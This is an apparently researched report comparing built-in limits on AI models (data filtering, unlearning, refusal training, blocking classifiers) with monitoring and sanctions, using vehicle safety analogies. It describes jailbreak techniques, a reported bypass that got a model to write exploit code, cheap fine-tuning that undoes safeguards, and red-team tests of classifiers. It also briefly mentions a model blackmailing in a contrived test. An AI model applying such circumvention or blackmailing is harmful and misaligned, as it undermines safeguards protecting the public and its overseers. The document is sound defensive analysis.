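# Built-in Capability Limits versus Monitoring and Sanctions for Deployed AI Models

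## The two approaches and how they are compared

An AI model that can write software or explain biology is useful to criminals for much the same reasons it is useful to everyone else. A company that releases such a model can address misuse in two broad ways. It can restrict the model so that a dangerous act fails when someone tries it, or it can leave the ability in place, monitor how people use it, and penalize those who misuse it. Most large developers do some of both, so the practical question is how much to rely on each. Governments have faced a similar question about speeding for decades, since they can require cars that can't exceed the limit or use cameras and fines to enforce it.

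OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider do something the software's owner never intended. A programmer may send this request to repair flaws before anyone else finds them, while an attacker may have copied the code from a target and want a way in. The text is the same in both cases, since an attacker can also write "my".

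Suppose the developer relies on restrictions. If it has removed the relevant skill from the model, both people get a poor answer, and if it has trained the model to decline such requests, both get a refusal. A separate program that screens requests can make finer distinctions. Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests to its model Claude Fable 5 into four categories: prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Fixing a flaw that someone has already identified is benign. Looking for flaws that other models or tools can also find is low-risk, and Anthropic expects many such requests to pass, though it still blocks a large fraction of them out of caution. Looking for flaws that other widely available models would miss is high-risk, and Anthropic aims to block it. Whether the request is blocked therefore depends largely on how hard the flaw is to find. The honest programmer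 and the attacker get the same result, even though Anthropic says that whether high-risk work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and under what authorization.

Now suppose the developer relies on monitoring and sanctions. The model answers both people, and the developer keeps a record. The programmer fixes the code. The attacker comes back to ask for a working break-in tool, then for ways to hide from the target's security software. Together, the requests look worse than any one of them alone. A program flags the account, an employee reviews it, and the developer warns the user, closes the account or calls the police. The programmer has lost only some privacy, but the attacker already has the first answer and may have used it before anyone reviewed the account.

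*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, advises developers to rewrite rules of the form "users are not allowed to" as requirements of the form "safeguards must prevent users from being able to". This change illustrates the difference between the two approaches, since the original rule allows for a penalty after a violation, while the new requirement calls for a barrier to prevent it.

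### Terms

A model consists largely of numbers called weights, which determine its output for a given input. Training sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them using examples, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to produce. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of data, to fit it to a task or change how it responds.

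The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls, and users send their requests over the internet, so the developer can read, record or stop any request. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machine and fine-tune them, and the developer sees none of this. Usage monitoring therefore requires a closed model, or an open one that a company hosts for others.

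Knowledge or skill is dual-use when it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. For example, *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that training data about pathogens helps a model assist with vaccines, but the same ability could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Few abilities serve only attackers, so removing one usually takes something away from honest users too, though abilities differ in how much they favor attackers or honest users.

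A built-in limit is a technical restriction that stops an act at the moment anyone tries it. Usage monitoring means recording and reviewing how people use a model to find misuse. A sanction is a penalty for misuse the developer has found, such as a warning, an account ban or a report to the police.

Some limits include an override, which is a way past the limit that the designers built in deliberately. Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) is a vehicle system that takes the local speed limit from road signs or a digital map and either warns the driver or holds the car to the limit. European Union rules from 2019 require that drivers be able to exceed the speed the system prompts and to switch the system off. In one design that Carsten, Ezenwa and colleagues (2020) tested in *ISA Interface Study*, the limiter disengaged when the driver pushed the accelerator down by at least 30% of its range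 within a quarter of a second. It re-engaged once the car was back within the limit.

The nearest equivalent in AI is verified access, where a developer checks a user's identity and purpose and then lifts some restrictions. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes being blocked while using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The error message included a link to request an adjustment, and Anthropic approved Helton for dual-use cybersecurity work a few days after registration.

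Circumvention means getting past a limit in a way its designers did not intend. A driver can ask a sober friend to blow into a breath-test device. A user can try a jailbreak, which is a way of phrasing or arranging requests so that a model answers what it should refuse. Bengio and colleagues list several kinds, including writing the request in Morse code and splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions spread over separate conversations. A universal jailbreak works across a class of requests. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, define it more strictly, as a procedure that a machine can run, or a person can follow with trivial effort, to turn a question into an input that gets the same response as unrestricted access. Someone with the weights of an open model can also fine-tune it to stop refusing.

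Overrides and circumventions both let people past a limit, but frequent use of each suggests a different problem. A driver who overrides a speed limiter to get out of a truck's way is using the car as its makers intended. If drivers do this constantly, the limit may be set at the wrong level or the map may be wrong. Frequent circumvention is better evidence that the limit is weak.

### The order in which safeguards act

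Developers apply the earliest safeguards before releasing a model. Data filtering removes material on a dangerous subject from the training data so that the model does not learn it. Unlearning changes a trained model to remove knowledge or skills it already has. When either method succeeds, the model still attempts requests on the subject but answers them badly, with no visible sign of a safeguard.

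Other safeguards act when a request arrives. One is refusal, in which a model declines certain requests that it may be able to fulfil. Developers train the model to do this before release, for instance by fine-tuning it on examples of declined requests. The underlying ability usually stays in the weights, so jailbreaks can bring it out.

A blocking filter, which engineers call a classifier, is a separate program that reads requests or answers and stops those it scores as dangerous. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical system in which one filter checks each request before the model receives it, and a second reads the request and the answer together before the user sees any of the answer. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), separate programs that flag dangerous requests or answers are now standard for the most capable models. The paper treats training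 the model itself as the first line of defense, but not yet a sufficient one.

Review and sanctions come last. Clymer and colleagues describe a typical sequence in which repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, and further ones lead to a warning and then a ban. In the worst cases, an employee reads the record and reports the user to the authorities. Real practice looks similar. Anthropic's help pages list repeated violations of its usage policy among the grounds for a ban, and give banned users a form for appeals. A ban has less effect if the user can easily open another account, which is why their hypothetical system includes identity checks.

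This report counts blocking filters as built-in limits because a filter that withholds an answer prevents the act. Other groupings are possible, since filters lie outside the model's weights and somebody who downloads an open-weight model gets it without the developer's filter. Bengio and colleagues accordingly class filters with monitoring and control, apart from the safeguards "baked into the model parameters", and the Frontier Model Forum groups them with human review and escalation to law enforcement. Both groupings make sense for an engineer deciding where to install a safeguard, but the choice between prevention and punishment depends on whether the user gets the answer.

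The filters' records are also used for monitoring. In Clymer and colleagues' system, each filter logs the incidents it blocks, and a run of them triggers the suspension. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how Anthropic uses the same classifiers to decide when to alter or stop an answer and when to take action against an account. A classifier that only flags a conversation and lets the answer through counts as monitoring. Anthropic also summarizes individual interactions and analyzes the summaries to catch misuse that shows only in aggregate.

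### Why vehicles are a useful comparison

AI models have been in mass use for only a few years, and nobody has a good count of how often people misuse them. Road safety has a much longer record, and authorities have tried both devices and penalties against three dangerous habits. They have used limiters against speeding, as well as cameras and fines. They have used ignition interlocks against drunk driving, which keep a vehicle from starting until the driver gives a sober breath sample, as well as license suspensions and jail. They have also used interlocks that kept the engine off until the seat belt was fastened, as well as tickets for driving without one. Police forces and hospitals already record arrests, injuries and deaths, so researchers can often see what happened after a device or penalty was introduced.

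Legal scholars wrote about this choice well before current AI models existed. In *Structural Laws and the Puzzle of Regulating Behavior* (2006), Cheng contrasts "fiat", a prohibition that police and prosecutors enforce after the fact, with "structure", which restricts behavior directly, and argues that legislatures rely too heavily on fiat. In *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (2013), Rich examines devices intended to make an offense impossible, which he calls "impossibility structures".

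A Stanford CIS commentary (2010) on the work of the internet scholar Jonathan Zittrain distinguishes designs that make detection and punishment more likely, such as traffic-light cameras, from designs that make the wrongful act harder or impossible, such as speed bumps. Even a fully automatic camera belongs with usage monitoring rather than built-in limits, because it does not physically slow drivers down. The table follows this division.

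| Vehicle measure | AI measure | What the two have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limiter | Refusal (or blocking filter) | Stops the act as someone tries it |
| Override button | Verified access | Gives a legitimate user a planned way past the limit |
| Speed camera | Usage monitoring | Records the act without stopping it |
| License suspension | Account ban | Takes the tool away after misuse |

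The pairs are imperfect, most obviously because a speeding driver, unlike an attacker, is seldom trying to defeat the machine. In both columns, devices and penalties are also sometimes combined. As Rich notes in *When preventing crime stunts moral growth*, a judge may order an ignition interlock for a convicted drunk driver who wants to keep driving, which makes the limit part of the sentence.

### Five measures

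These safeguards can do well on one measure and badly on another, so it helps to compare them on the same five: how much misuse each one stops, how often people override or circumvent it, how many honest users it blocks, how likely a misuser is to be caught, and whether people accept it.

The amount of misuse stopped is the hardest to observe, since it includes acts that people never attempted because they expected to fail or be punished. Vehicle researchers use stand-ins such as average speed, repeat offenses and crashes. AI developers hire testers to attack their own safeguards and count the harmful requests that get through. Clymer and colleagues propose recording the testers' effort as well. The developer would give testers a fixed set of harmful requests and plot how many have been answered against the time spent evading the safeguards. This seems a better guide than the success rate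 alone, because a safeguard that fails after forty hours may still stop someone who would have quit after two.

Overrides and circumventions need separate counts, and circumventions also need to be weighted by severity, because one universal jailbreak that circulates publicly can matter more than a hundred tricks that each work once. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. It scores how much a technique adds to the tools an attacker already has, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it.

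A false refusal occurs when the model or a filter blocks a legitimate request. Developers can adjust the threshold for blocking to miss less misuse but cause more false refusals, or the reverse. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the range of mostly harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution, and it made this margin wider for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models.

The share of honest requests that a filter blocks can be very different from the share of blocked requests that were honest, although the two figures have similar names. In an invented example, a model receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the honest ones. It blocks 950 harmful requests and 9,990 honest ones, so about nine in ten blocked requests are honest, even though only 1% of honest requests are blocked. The same arithmetic applies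 to flags that lead to warnings or bans, where a mistake harms the user more than losing one answer does.

The chance of being caught is the share of misuse that leads to a sanction. It matters most for monitoring, which deters only people who expect to be caught. For a speed camera, one can estimate this chance by comparing the number of tickets with the speeds of all passing cars. An AI company knows how many accounts it has banned, but it doesn't know the total amount of misuse, which includes everything it failed to notice. A rising number of bans could therefore mean better detection or more misuse.

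Acceptance covers whether people keep using a product with the safeguard and whether they would support a rule requiring it. Carsten and colleagues asked drivers to rate each ISA design for usefulness and satisfaction, on scales from −2 to +2, and for annoyance, from −50 to +50. They considered annoyance especially important because irritated drivers would tend to switch the system off and lose much of its safety benefit. Similarly, an irritated AI user can switch to a competitor or download an open-weight model. Monitoring annoys people for a different reason, which is that someone has to keep records of what they asked. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which lifts some blocks for security professionals, requires data retention so the company can check them for misuse, though certain organizations are exempt.

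## Removing dangerous knowledge and skills from the model

Refusals and blocking filters leave a dangerous ability in the weights, so some developers try to produce a model that lacks the ability. This matters most for open-weight models, whose users can remove both safeguards.

Most of a language model's knowledge comes from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights so that it better predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. A developer who wants a model without knowledge of a subject can change the text before pretraining, change how that text affects the weights during pretraining, or alter the finished model. Altering the finished model is usually cheapest but has also proved the easiest to reverse.

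### Filtering whole documents

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a project of the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, is the most detailed public test of document filtering. The researchers wanted models that would know little about biological weapons but otherwise be normal. For safety, their stand-in for weapons knowledge was biology that is close to weapons work but not hazardous in itself.

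Their filter begins with a blocklist of key terms, which a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subjects. A simple program then searched all the training data for those terms and kept any document with fewer than two of them. This step took little compute and let through about 92% of the pretraining documents.

A blocklist can't distinguish a paper on making a pathogen more infectious from a hospital's advice on hand washing, because both may mention pathogens several times. In the second step, the researchers therefore ran the flagged documents through a classifier, a small model they had trained on about 198,000 labeled examples. They dropped documents that the classifier scored above a threshold. Finally, they replaced the dropped documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, so that the training data would contain about as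 much science as before.

The strong version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a shorter final phase that emphasizes high-quality text. The weak version filtered the pretraining data the same way but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96% of documents. Running the classifier took less than 1% as much computing power as training the model.

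The larger drawback is that filtering also removes harmless material. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier catches 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are actually hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, and they consider building better classifiers a tractable engineering problem.

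### How well the ignorance held

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), on 550 billion tokens. They gave the models a public multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology, with four answers per question. Always picking the longest answer would score 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers made two harder versions. One dropped every question that other models could answer from the options alone. The other measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, without showing the options together.

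On this second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the first, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models treated with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of a subject. The filtered models may therefore have partial knowledge, or may just be good at multiple-choice tests. Filtering caused no apparent loss on general tests of common sense, reading comprehension and subjects other than biology.

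The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models for about 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights) on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. In earlier work, safeguards added after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred steps, and often within dozens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best of those safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also didn't restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking. Companies often fine-tune open models on their own documents, and they could accidentally restore a dangerous ability if the safeguard is fragile.

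Still, O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the safeguard would take less than $100 of computing if the attacker already had suitable text and knew how to fine-tune a language model. The text may be harder to get. The public test and its accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues think a good dataset for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. If so, the safeguard works mostly because the right data is hard to assemble, and it will be weak wherever someone has already published that data in a convenient form.

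Filtering also does little when the user supplies the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each abstract along with its question. The filtered models performed well because they could still reason about a text on a subject missing from their training data. A model with a search tool could find such texts itself. Adding circuit breaking made the models fail even when given the abstract, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. The researchers note that somebody who can search for the material could also read it without a model's help. This is a fair point about looking up a fact, but it seems weaker when the model explains a difficult paper or combines several.

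The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology. They had a language model rewrite the dangerous documents to include errors, then mixed the rewritten documents into the final phase of training. This often increased the filtered models' scores on the test. They guess that the false documents resembled real biology enough to help the models exploit the test's format.

### Filtering tokens

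A document on an innocent subject can contain a few dangerous sentences, and models can learn from small fragments. OpenAI's early model GPT-2 learned some basic French from occasional French quotations in English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore score each token instead of each document. They either keep a flagged token in the text without training the model to predict it, or replace it with a blank marker. The rest of the document can still be used for training.

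They used medicine as the subject to remove and biology as the neighboring subject to keep. Their main measure was loss, which is high when a model predicts a text badly. In their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering raised the loss on medical text to that of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Document filtering raised it to that of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. On open-ended health questions, the token-filtered model was correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered one. For the same reduction in medical knowledge, token filtering also reduced knowledge of biology less than document filtering did.

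Rathi and Radford found that their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. This suggests that a model does not have to understand a subject to recognize which questions to refuse, so a developer could plausibly combine filtering with refusal training.

### Confining a subject to weights that can be deleted

All filtering depends on labels, and the model still learns from any dangerous document that the classifier misses. Shilov and colleagues' method tolerates some of these mistakes. They reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Text labeled as being about that subject adjusts only the reserved weights, while text labeled as harmless trains the rest of the network with the reserved part switched off. Text that the classifier couldn't label confidently can adjust any weight, but in practice its dangerous content mostly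 changes the reserved ones. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, which removes much of the dangerous knowledge that the labels missed.

Researchers tested the method on a model with 254 million parameters that they trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. Restoring the lost biology took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning. It took just as many after strict data filtering, but only 13 million after unlearning. The method made training on everything else about 6% less efficient.

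*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) uses the same idea to get several versions of a model from one training run. The researchers add a small module for each restricted subject, which the developer can switch on or off after training. They tested virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, switching off a module had nearly the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data. With four restricted subjects, they could offer five versions of the model for about a fifth of what it would cost to train all five separately. A company could keep a module on for users it has checked, or publish the weights without it. However, the researchers attacked the models with only about half a million tokens of fine-tuning, and they expect a better-equipped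 attacker to recover some of the ability.

### Unlearning and suppression during training

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained. RMU, the method researchers most often use for comparison, changes the weights so that text on the unwanted subject produces meaningless internal activity, while trying to preserve the activity that other text produces. It needs no new pretraining run and can make a model do poorly on tests of the subject. But fine-tuning quickly restores the knowledge, probably because RMU disrupts access to what the model learned without erasing it.

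In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) apply this kind of suppression during pretraining. They first filter out the documents with the most medical content, which contain 20% of all tokens. Then, after every 50 steps of ordinary training, they take one step that adjusts the weights to make the model worse at predicting the most medical of the removed documents. The ordinary training between these steps repairs most of the accidental damage to the model's knowledge of other subjects.

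To compare methods, they fine-tuned each model on text from PubMed, a medical literature database, and counted how many tokens it needed before it predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives their results for models with 1.03 billion parameters.

| Method | Tokens needed to restore medical performance | Relative to document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 100,000 | 1 |
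| Document filtering, then unlearning (RMU) | 150,000 | 1.5 |
| Token filtering | 230,000 | 2.2 |
| Document filtering with suppression (DETER) | 2,090,000 | 20.4 |

The advantage of suppression grew with model size, from about 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. Suppression reduced the models' performance in biology somewhat, though less than token filtering or unlearning did at the largest size. Even so, two million tokens is only about as much text as fifteen or twenty novels, and 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. Glarou and Jaggi report that every method they tested eventually failed.

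By Rathi and Radford's measure of computing power, token filtering looked hundreds of times stronger than document filtering, but in the table it took only about twice as much text to undo. A model's lack of the filtered knowledge at release and its resistance to regaining that knowledge through fine-tuning are separate properties, and someone publishing weights needs both. The token counts can't be compared between studies because the models, subjects and definitions of recovery differ.

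### Contrary evidence from biological models

Some AI models work on DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary language. Scientists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein, among other things. Their developers usually release the weights, and often rely on data filtering to limit misuse. For example, the developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans and other animals, out of its training data.

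Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested that safeguard with a set of evaluations called BioRiskEval. They fine-tuned Evo 2 on some viruses and checked whether it improved on related ones it hadn't seen. It improved on other species in the same genus, and after 50 steps, which took less than an hour on a single high-end chip, it predicted them about as well as harmless sequences like those in its original training data. It improved much more slowly on viruses from other genera. In one virus family, 1,000 steps improved the predictions by about 20%, and in another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

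They also found that Evo 2 had contained some of the relevant information all along. Simple statistical models fitted to its internal activity could predict the effects of mutations about as well as models fitted to that of ESM-2, a protein model whose developers hadn't filtered out these viruses. But ESM-2 differs from Evo 2 in many other ways, so this comparison can't show how effective Evo 2's filter was.

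Maiwald and colleagues ran the cleaner experiment for the AI Security Institute. They trained protein models of the ESM-2 design at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, both with viral proteins in the data and with them filtered out. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only about a third as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but just as much on other proteins. Filtering mostly hurt performance on retroviruses, the family that the unfiltered models handled best.

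Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored the lost performance, at a computing cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model. AISI's own summary, *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), describes the filter as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". It adds that developers have sometimes cited such filtering to justify releasing weights openly.

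Larger models needed more computing to recover. The 3-billion-parameter model took roughly three to six times as much as one about a fifth as large, so Maiwald and colleagues think computing could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. The data is less of an obstacle here than it was for O'Brien and colleagues, because most of the relevant protein sequences are public. But filtering out some virus families mostly affected performance on those families alone, and the models didn't make up the loss by learning from the others. This fits the difference Wei and colleagues found between species and genera, and it suggests that controlling access to a limited set of sequences could be worthwhile. Both studies measured performance on viral data. They didn't measure whether anyone could do more harm with the restored models, and nobody yet has a good way to infer that from performance.

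### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of a skill

The experiments so far concern subjects that can be marked out in a body of text. Hacking is harder to mark out, as a recent commercial release suggests. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. "Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills" (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on a test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a build without the removal. Its predecessor had scored 33%.

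The removal doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%. But it canceled only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, so the model Moonshot released was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. Defenders who use the model to test their own systems face the same 9.5-point drop in its success rate as attackers.

How Moonshot built K3.1 Pro may partly explain this. Kimi, Moonshot's product brand, describes the model as a version of the existing Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage that follows pretraining. The removal presumably affected only this later stage and left whatever K3 had already learned. Much of the added training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. A skill that develops through practice on ordinary programming tasks doesn't come from a particular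 document that a filter could delete.

More generally, data filtering can only remove knowledge and skills that the remaining data doesn't also teach. Facts about a particular virus come from a fairly small number of documents, and a model that never saw those documents can't easily work the facts out. Finding a flaw in a program, however, depends mostly on understanding what the program does, including what its author overlooked. A model learns this from all the code it reads and every bug it fixes, so filtering out everything that contributes to the skill would also make the model a poor programmer.

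It's hard to say how much of K3.1 Pro's hacking ability came from its general skill. K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% on Moonshot's internal test of long programming tasks, up from 55.95% for K3. That is a much smaller rise than on the exploit test, but the two scales aren't comparable, and the filter may also have missed relevant material. The cybersecurity module that Roland and colleagues built doesn't answer the question either, because they trained it on cybersecurity research papers and measured how well the model predicted similar papers, not how well it could break into a computer.

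Removing a tendency to behave in a certain way seems harder still. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied odd behaviors in a version of Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Such models are often trained on examples from an older "teacher" model. Deleting some sets of these examples left the behavior in place, but having a different teacher answer the same prompts removed it. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from few documents, but fails for general tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can pick up almost anywhere.

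Moonshot promised to publish K3.1 Pro's full weights by November 4, 2026. Nobody appears to have published a test of how much fine-tuning it would take to restore the missing 9.5 points. Given how the other safeguards fared, it probably wouldn't take much.

### Anthropic's choice and O'Brien's reply

Anthropic chose blocking filters over data removal to keep its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. Jerry Wei, who works there and had no part in BioRiskEval, says one concern was that data removal would become brittle as models get better at doing their own research, since a capable model could look up or work out what it never learned. He also considers the company's filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, more adaptable to different threats and easier to update when someone finds a new jailbreak. A company can retrain a filter while the model stays in service, but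 if it fails to remove dangerous data before pretraining, the problem remains until the next model.

Wei acknowledges that the tradeoff could be different for other threats, especially in fields with little dual-use information. This suggests that harm to legitimate work in biology and chemistry was also a reason against removing data.

Kyle O'Brien, first author of *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed the account but didn't think it should change people's minds about filtering. He asked, among other things, how much dangerous ability Anthropic's filtering had removed relative to the useful knowledge nearby, and how rigorous the filtering had been. These questions matter because a crude filter can make filtering in general look bad. A blocklist that removes most of virology will hurt virologists, but Rathi and Radford's results suggest that a finer filter would spare more of the neighboring science.

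Some of the disagreement arises because O'Brien's paper is mainly about open-weight models, for which Anthropic's solution isn't available. A developer of a closed model has less need to remove dangerous knowledge, since attackers can't freely fine-tune the model and the company can block dangerous answers. Removing the data would still provide a second layer of protection if a jailbreak got past the filters, which is partly why O'Brien and colleagues recommend it.

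Wei's concern about research ability is harder to dismiss, and *Deep Ignorance* provides some support for it, since the filtered models did well once they had the relevant text. Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues all found that filtering makes a bigger difference in larger models, but they tested what models could do without looking anything up. Larger models are probably also better at using what they find, which would make filtering less effective when they can search. The 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* are far smaller than K3.1 Pro, which belongs to a class of around three trillion parameters. To settle the question, a leading developer would have to train two versions of a current model, one with the dangerous material and one without, and give both a search tool.

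## Refusals and blocking filters: how often they fail and whom they block

Even if a developer leaves a dangerous ability in a closed model, refusals and blocking filters can keep most people from using it. The best-defended models have both, because a filter may catch a request the model would have answered.

### How models learn to refuse

After pretraining, a language model continues whatever text it receives. If asked how to make a nerve agent, it may answer or produce more questions. Developers teach it to refuse by fine-tuning it on harmful requests paired with refusals. They also include harmless requests paired with helpful answers, because otherwise the model would learn to refuse far too often.

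Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model writes several answers to a request, a grader (a person or another model) scores them against the developer's rules, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI also teaches some models the text of the rules so that they reason about how the rules apply before they answer, a method it calls deliberative alignment.

Refusal training scores what the model writes. It does little to remove the underlying knowledge, much of which also helps with harmless questions. The model mostly learns to recognize certain kinds of requests and refuse them, and a jailbreak keeps it from recognizing a request as one it should refuse.

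The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) provides evidence that models with safeguards are still able to give prohibited information. When the institute's testers used the universal jailbreaks they had found, the models gave this information roughly as accurately as a similar model without safeguards.

Smarter models don't necessarily have stronger safeguards. When the institute compared models' scores on a hard science test with how well they resisted attacks in a public contest, the science scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. It concludes that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into them. A smarter model may even be easier to exploit if it understands a disguised request that a weaker filter misses.

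### How a blocking filter works

A blocking filter is usually a much smaller model than the one it guards. It outputs a score that roughly estimates how likely the text is to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the system blocks the request or stops the answer.

A filter that checks only the request can act before the model writes anything, but it has to predict what the answer would contain. Checking only the answer avoids that prediction, but the filter may lack the context to classify the text correctly without the question. Because a model writes its answer one token at a time, a filter on the answer can score the text as it appears and cut it off partway through.

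The threshold determines which mistakes the filter makes. In the invented example below, a model receives 100,000 requests, of which 200 are harmful, and the filter scores each request from 0 to 1.

| | Block scores above 0.9 | Block scores above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 140 | 190 |
| Harmful requests missed | 60 | 10 |
| Honest requests blocked | 100 | 2,000 |
| Honest requests answered | 99,700 | 97,800 |

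At the higher threshold, the filter blocks fewer honest requests than harmful ones. Lowering the threshold stops 50 more harmful requests but blocks 1,900 more honest ones, or 38 for each additional harmful request. The ratio worsens because the remaining harmful requests look the most like ordinary work. The lower threshold may make sense if the harmful requests are about biological weapons, but probably not if they are about shoplifting.

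Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a case of this trade-off. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

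Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and access returned on July 1, almost three weeks after the suspension. The new filter also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

To reduce missed misuse and false refusals together, the developer needs a filter that is better at telling harmful requests from honest ones.

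### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) is the most detailed published account of an attempt to build blocking filters. The filters are trained from a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content that are harmful or acceptable in a subject. A language model uses the list to write many example requests and answers, and the filters learn from these. If the policy changes, the developer can edit the list and generate new examples. Anthropic also trained the filters on large pools of harmless text to reduce false alarms.

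The 2025 design used one filter to check requests and another to check answers as the model generated them. In an automated test with thousands of machine-written jailbreaks, 86% succeeded against the model without filters and 4.4% against the model with them. The filters increased the computing needed to run the model by about 23% and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the extra computing and refusals limited how widely Anthropic could use the system.

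Each filter checked only half of the conversation, and attackers later found ways to make both halves look harmless when read separately. Cunningham and colleagues so tried an "exchange" filter, which checks the answer together with the request. They set the thresholds of the old and new systems to refuse the same share (0.1%) of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, so that neither could look stronger just by blocking more.

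Paid testers then tried to get the systems to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Filter design | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
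| Separate request and answer filters | 695,000 | 13 | 19 |
| Exchange filter | 226,000 | 2 | 9 |
| Two-stage exchange filters | 569,000 | 5 | 9 |

The exchange filter did about twice as well as the older design, though two vulnerabilities are too few for a precise comparison. Testers found four attacks that worked against the older design on all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours each. They found one such attack against the exchange filter, after 100 hours.

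The exchange filter cost about 50% more to run than the older pair, so the researchers split the work into two stages. A cheaper filter reads everything and passes the most suspicious material, roughly a tenth, to a more accurate one. A false alarm in the first stage only adds some computing, because the second stage makes the decision. Together with newer models and other engineering improvements, the two-stage design cut the running cost by a factor of 5.4.

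In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to the guarded model's internal activity. The model computes this activity anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The second stage combines the probe with a separate filter. The whole system used about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange filter. If the 23% figure for the 2025 design is a fair starting point, the new filters add around 1% to the compute needed to run the model. In a trial on real traffic, where the system recorded its decisions without acting on them, it flagged 0.05% of requests.

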